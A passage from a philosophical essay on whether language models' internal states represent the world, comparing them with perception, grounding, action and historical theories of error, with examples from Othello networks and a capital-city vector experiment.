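Othello is different, because the transcript "C5, C4" leads to only one position. A defender of the objection can therefore accept everything the parity argument proves and still distinguish perceivers, who get things right that their signals don't determine, from the Othello network, which works out a position that its transcript does determine.

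An imaginary case might repair the argument. Suppose an animal lives where every object is exactly 1 metre tall, so the size of an object's image fixes its distance. An image 1.7 mm tall, for example, means that the object is 10 metres away. It would be odd to deny that this animal sees distance merely because its surroundings are more regular than ours, which suggests that a state fixed by the input can still be a state of the world. The objector can fairly reply that a 2-metre object might arrive tomorrow and fool the animal, while no Othello position can depart from what the moves and rules imply. The dispute then returns to whether a game position is independent enough of the moves to count as something in the world.

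### What vision adds to the image

The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as a kind of unconscious inference. He held that we see whatever would normally have to be there to produce the signals we receive. One of his examples is that pressing on the outer corner of an eye makes a patch of light appear towards the nose. Light that reaches that part of the retina usually comes from the direction of the nose, so the brain computes from its input a scene with light there, even though there is none.

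In *Vision* (1982), David Marr tried to say what such inferences would have to compute. Since an image is compatible with many scenes, a visual system has to rely on assumptions that are usually true. One that Marr discusses, from Shimon Ullman's work on how people see the shape of a moving object, is that the object is rigid. If it is also far enough away, three views of four points that don't all lie in one plane determine the points' arrangement in depth, except that the mirror image of that arrangement would produce the same views. Given rigidity, then, a few images nearly determine the arrangement, much as a list of Othello moves determines the board position given the rules. But the images don't guarantee that the object is rigid, since a flexible one could produce the same three views.

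In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity to a stimulus. Some simple organisms turn towards light by responding to its intensity at different points on their bodies. The light's effect on those points is enough to explain the behaviour, so Burge sees no need to say that the organism represents a lamp or a window. On his view, perception begins with *constancies*, which are capacities to represent a property as the same while the stimulation changes. If someone 20 metres from a door walks 10 metres towards it, the door's image on the retina doubles in height, but the door doesn't seem to grow.

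Burge thinks perceptual constancies add objectivity. They separate a door's own properties, for example, from the effects of lighting and the viewer's distance and angle. The resulting state represents the door's size, and can misrepresent it. Burge doesn't think this requires language or concepts, and attributes it to some insects and spiders.

A constancy connects many images with one size, whereas in the example of the two objects one image could come from many sizes. Othello has a counterpart only to the constancy. Playing C5, C6, D6 leads to the same board as playing D6, C6, C5, and a network that recognises this has found something that stays the same while the tokens change. Vafa and colleagues' compression test measures nearly the same ability, and the network trained on random Othello games did very well on it. It would be a stretch to call this perception, since Burge's constancies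 concern properties of a physical environment. But the comparison suggests that a network can separate a state from the different inputs that lead to it, even when each input fixes the state.

### Contact through other people's words

If a perceiver and a language model both compute their states from inputs, critics need another way to distinguish them. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) collects several proposed differences. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, for example, hold that word meanings must have a basis in perception and action. The paper finds a common argument behind such proposals: thought requires sensory capacities, language models have none, and so they don't think. That argument would apply to a text-only model whether or not its input text determined any world state. Someone who accepts it can also make an exception for models that process images and sound or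 control a body.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) describes one version of the difference, the view that human learners avoid the octopus's predicament because their input is tied to the things that words refer to. Light from a cup normally reaches someone's eyes because a cup is in front of them, whereas the word "cup" reaches a model because somebody wrote it.

Words could still carry information about cups indirectly, but Williams points out that people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, future, false or fictional, so the word "cup" often occurs without a cup. People also sometimes see things that are not there, as the patch of light near the nose shows, but less often. Still, researchers have recovered the layout of cities from text, so weak links in individual sentences can add up to a strong one over a corpus.

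Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also depend on testimony, as most do for what they know about uranium. The comparison is imperfect because someone who hears that uranium is a heavy metal has probably lifted something heavy and touched some metal, whereas a text-only model learns every word through other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't think it prevents reference.

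*Meaning without reference in large language models* also questions whether reference determines meaning. People understand "unicorn" although the word refers to nothing that exists. If much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and ideas, a text-only learner might acquire that part without contact with what the word refers to. But this doesn't help with a word such as "Malmö", where the question is which city the word refers to.

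### Walking closer

A perceiver can also act to change the next signal. Suppose the observer with one eye walks 5 metres towards the object.

| Object | Starting distance | Image at the start | Image after walking 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre tall | 10 metres | 1.7 mm | 3.4 mm |
| 2 metres tall | 20 metres | 1.7 mm | 2.3 mm |

The nearer object's image doubles in size, while the other object's image grows by only a third. If the observer knows roughly how far they walked, they can tell which object they are looking at. A language model can't do anything like this during pretraining, because it receives the next text in the dataset regardless of what it predicted for the last one.

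*Meaning Versus Information, Prediction Versus Memory, and Question Versus Answer* holds that only such actions can solve the problem of the room with the lights. For example, suppose one light comes on whenever a camera outside points at an edge with a certain slant. If the observer moves the camera and the light stays on only along one diagonal path, that path has the same slant as the edge.

Searle's description of the robot suggests a reply. The man inside already sends out symbols that move the robot's arms, without knowing that they do. Likewise, the observer may know only that pulling a certain lever keeps the light on, and not that the lever moves a camera diagonally. Action reveals new relations between outputs and inputs, but it leaves open what connects those relations to edges.

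Action doesn't distinguish perceivers from all language models either. A person who can't move can still see. A recording of the walk, together with the distance covered, contains the same evidence about the object's height as the walk itself, so a passive learner could use it. Many models also now act as agents, running programs or browsing websites and then reading the results.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither a body nor a second kind of input is enough to connect a model's states to the world. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure in finding the apple did not train the language model, so on their account the model's states gain no new connection to apples. They reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, because there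 is no evident reason why that task would make it track anything beyond patterns in images and text.

In their more recent post, they see more promise in models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and records of a robot's actions. At least some of those models' internal states survive training because they help the system choose actions that succeed. On this view, the important question about a body is whether its successes and failures shaped the system's internal states.

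### Correction and function

Another proposed difference is that perceivers learn of their mistakes from the world. Someone who mistakes a distant wall for a nearby kerb will find out by walking. Next-token training corrects a model against text, so if the text is wrong, training pushes the model towards the mistake.

Correction matters because a representation has to be capable of error. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from something else doesn't misrepresent anything. Many philosophers use a state's history to explain why it can be in error. Williams draws on Nicholas Shea's account, in which success is whatever outcome helped to establish a behaviour or keep it going, through natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the system's survival. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark flying things. The habit persists because such things have usually been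 food, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed even though the pellet was small, dark and flying.

The frog needn't be right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often represent a predator that isn't there, since a false alarm does less harm than being eaten. Burge uses this kind of case to argue against the whole approach. He argues that natural selection favors what helps an animal survive and reproduce, which may not be accuracy, so a biological function can't by itself explain why a perceptual state counts as accurate or mistaken.

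Kryszak, who imagined the heart-shaped chess position, also worries that the historical account counts too many things as representing. Engineers tune simple automatic controllers, such as those that keep an oven at a set temperature, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and Kryszak asks how these controllers differ from systems that do represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that such a controller represents temperature in a minimal way, because they don't think a system needs a mind or an understanding of language to have states with content. Burge would probably say that the controller only registers its sensor's reading, since it has no perceptual constancies.

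Kryszak ends with a version of the parity argument. If it is puzzling how a model's numbers get their meaning, it should also be puzzling how the chemicals in our skulls get theirs. The historical account is meant to answer both questions in the same way.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams asks whether an internal structure that matches part of the world affects what the system does, and whether the system succeeds *because* of the match. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, and they might even affect how the frog behaves, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

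Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick ran an experiment that bears on the first question. They gave language models a prompt that named the capital of France and asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a vector to their activity, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector on other prompts could change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". In many cases it only moved the capital higher in the model's ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams takes this as tentative evidence that relations between vectors affect what such models write.

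The answer to the second question depends on what counts as success. Suppose the capital of Poland officially moves to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and most still write "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, and it answers "Warsaw" too. That answer is an error if the model's task is to name the capital, just as it is when people give it, but it is still the best answer if the task is to predict the next word.

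Williams determines a model's task from its training. Next-token training strengthens likely continuations whether or not they are true, so a model with no other training succeeds when it answers "Warsaw". Many models are then trained further using human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its scores guide changes to the model. The raters prefer true answers partly because they are true, so "Warsaw" would be an error for a model trained this way.

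However, a model can answer successfully from an internal state that is wrong. Williams allows that a model trained only to predict next tokens might represent the real capitals as a step towards its predictions. When imitating someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a plausible mistake. If a model does represent the real capitals, an outdated record could be wrong about Poland even though "Warsaw" remained the right prediction. The theory doesn't settle whether a given model represents the capitals or uses only the association between the words.

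Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss Warsaw, but their criterion, whether training selected a state for the information it carries, leads to similar conclusions.

| | Next-token training only | Further training on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | "Warsaw" is a success; internal states may still represent real capitals if that helps prediction | "Warsaw" is an error |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | States may represent parts of the world in some limited domains, such as games; less clear for capitals | "Warsaw" is an error, because training selected states that made answers true |

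The difference is larger for prompts that contain examples. In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that such a prompt can set a task with a standard of truth, even for a model trained only on next-token prediction. The prompt about France and Poland seems to do this. "Warsaw" might then be an error after all, whereas for Williams the training would still make it a success.

The standard of success also affects how to interpret experiments. Chen and colleagues judged their edits to city locations by whether the model named the right country. Their models had no training on human feedback, so Williams says the researchers should have measured whether the edits made the models' answers more or less probable as continuations of text, even where the text is wrong about geography.

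Williams may distinguish the two kinds of training too sharply. Suppose the raters haven't heard about Kraków either. They will prefer "Warsaw", and human feedback will strengthen the outdated answer just as next-token training would. A defender can compare the raters to the frog and say that true answers have usually earned their approval, but likely continuations of factual sentences have usually been true as well. If next-token training rewards only agreement with the text, then feedback arguably rewards only agreement with the raters. Raters, unlike a fixed collection of text, can at least look something up. Training on programs that a computer runs and checks depends less on anyone's beliefs, because the reward depends on whether the program passes its tests.

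In computer-generated Othello, the two standards for "Warsaw" can't give different results, because the transcripts never lag behind the official position. A network that predicts an illegal move has failed both at predicting text and at following the game. Testing on such games therefore can't show which standard applies to the network's internal states.

The same test applies to the network trained on sensorigraph recordings. Suppose a person wearing the implant mistakes a 2-metre statue 20 metres away for a 1-metre statue 10 metres away, and says, "What a small statue." The person is wrong, but a network that predicts those words has done exactly what its training rewarded, even though its data include everything the person saw. On the historical account, the difference arises because people's visual systems developed under pressure to get sizes and distances roughly right, while the network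 developed under pressure to match the recording.
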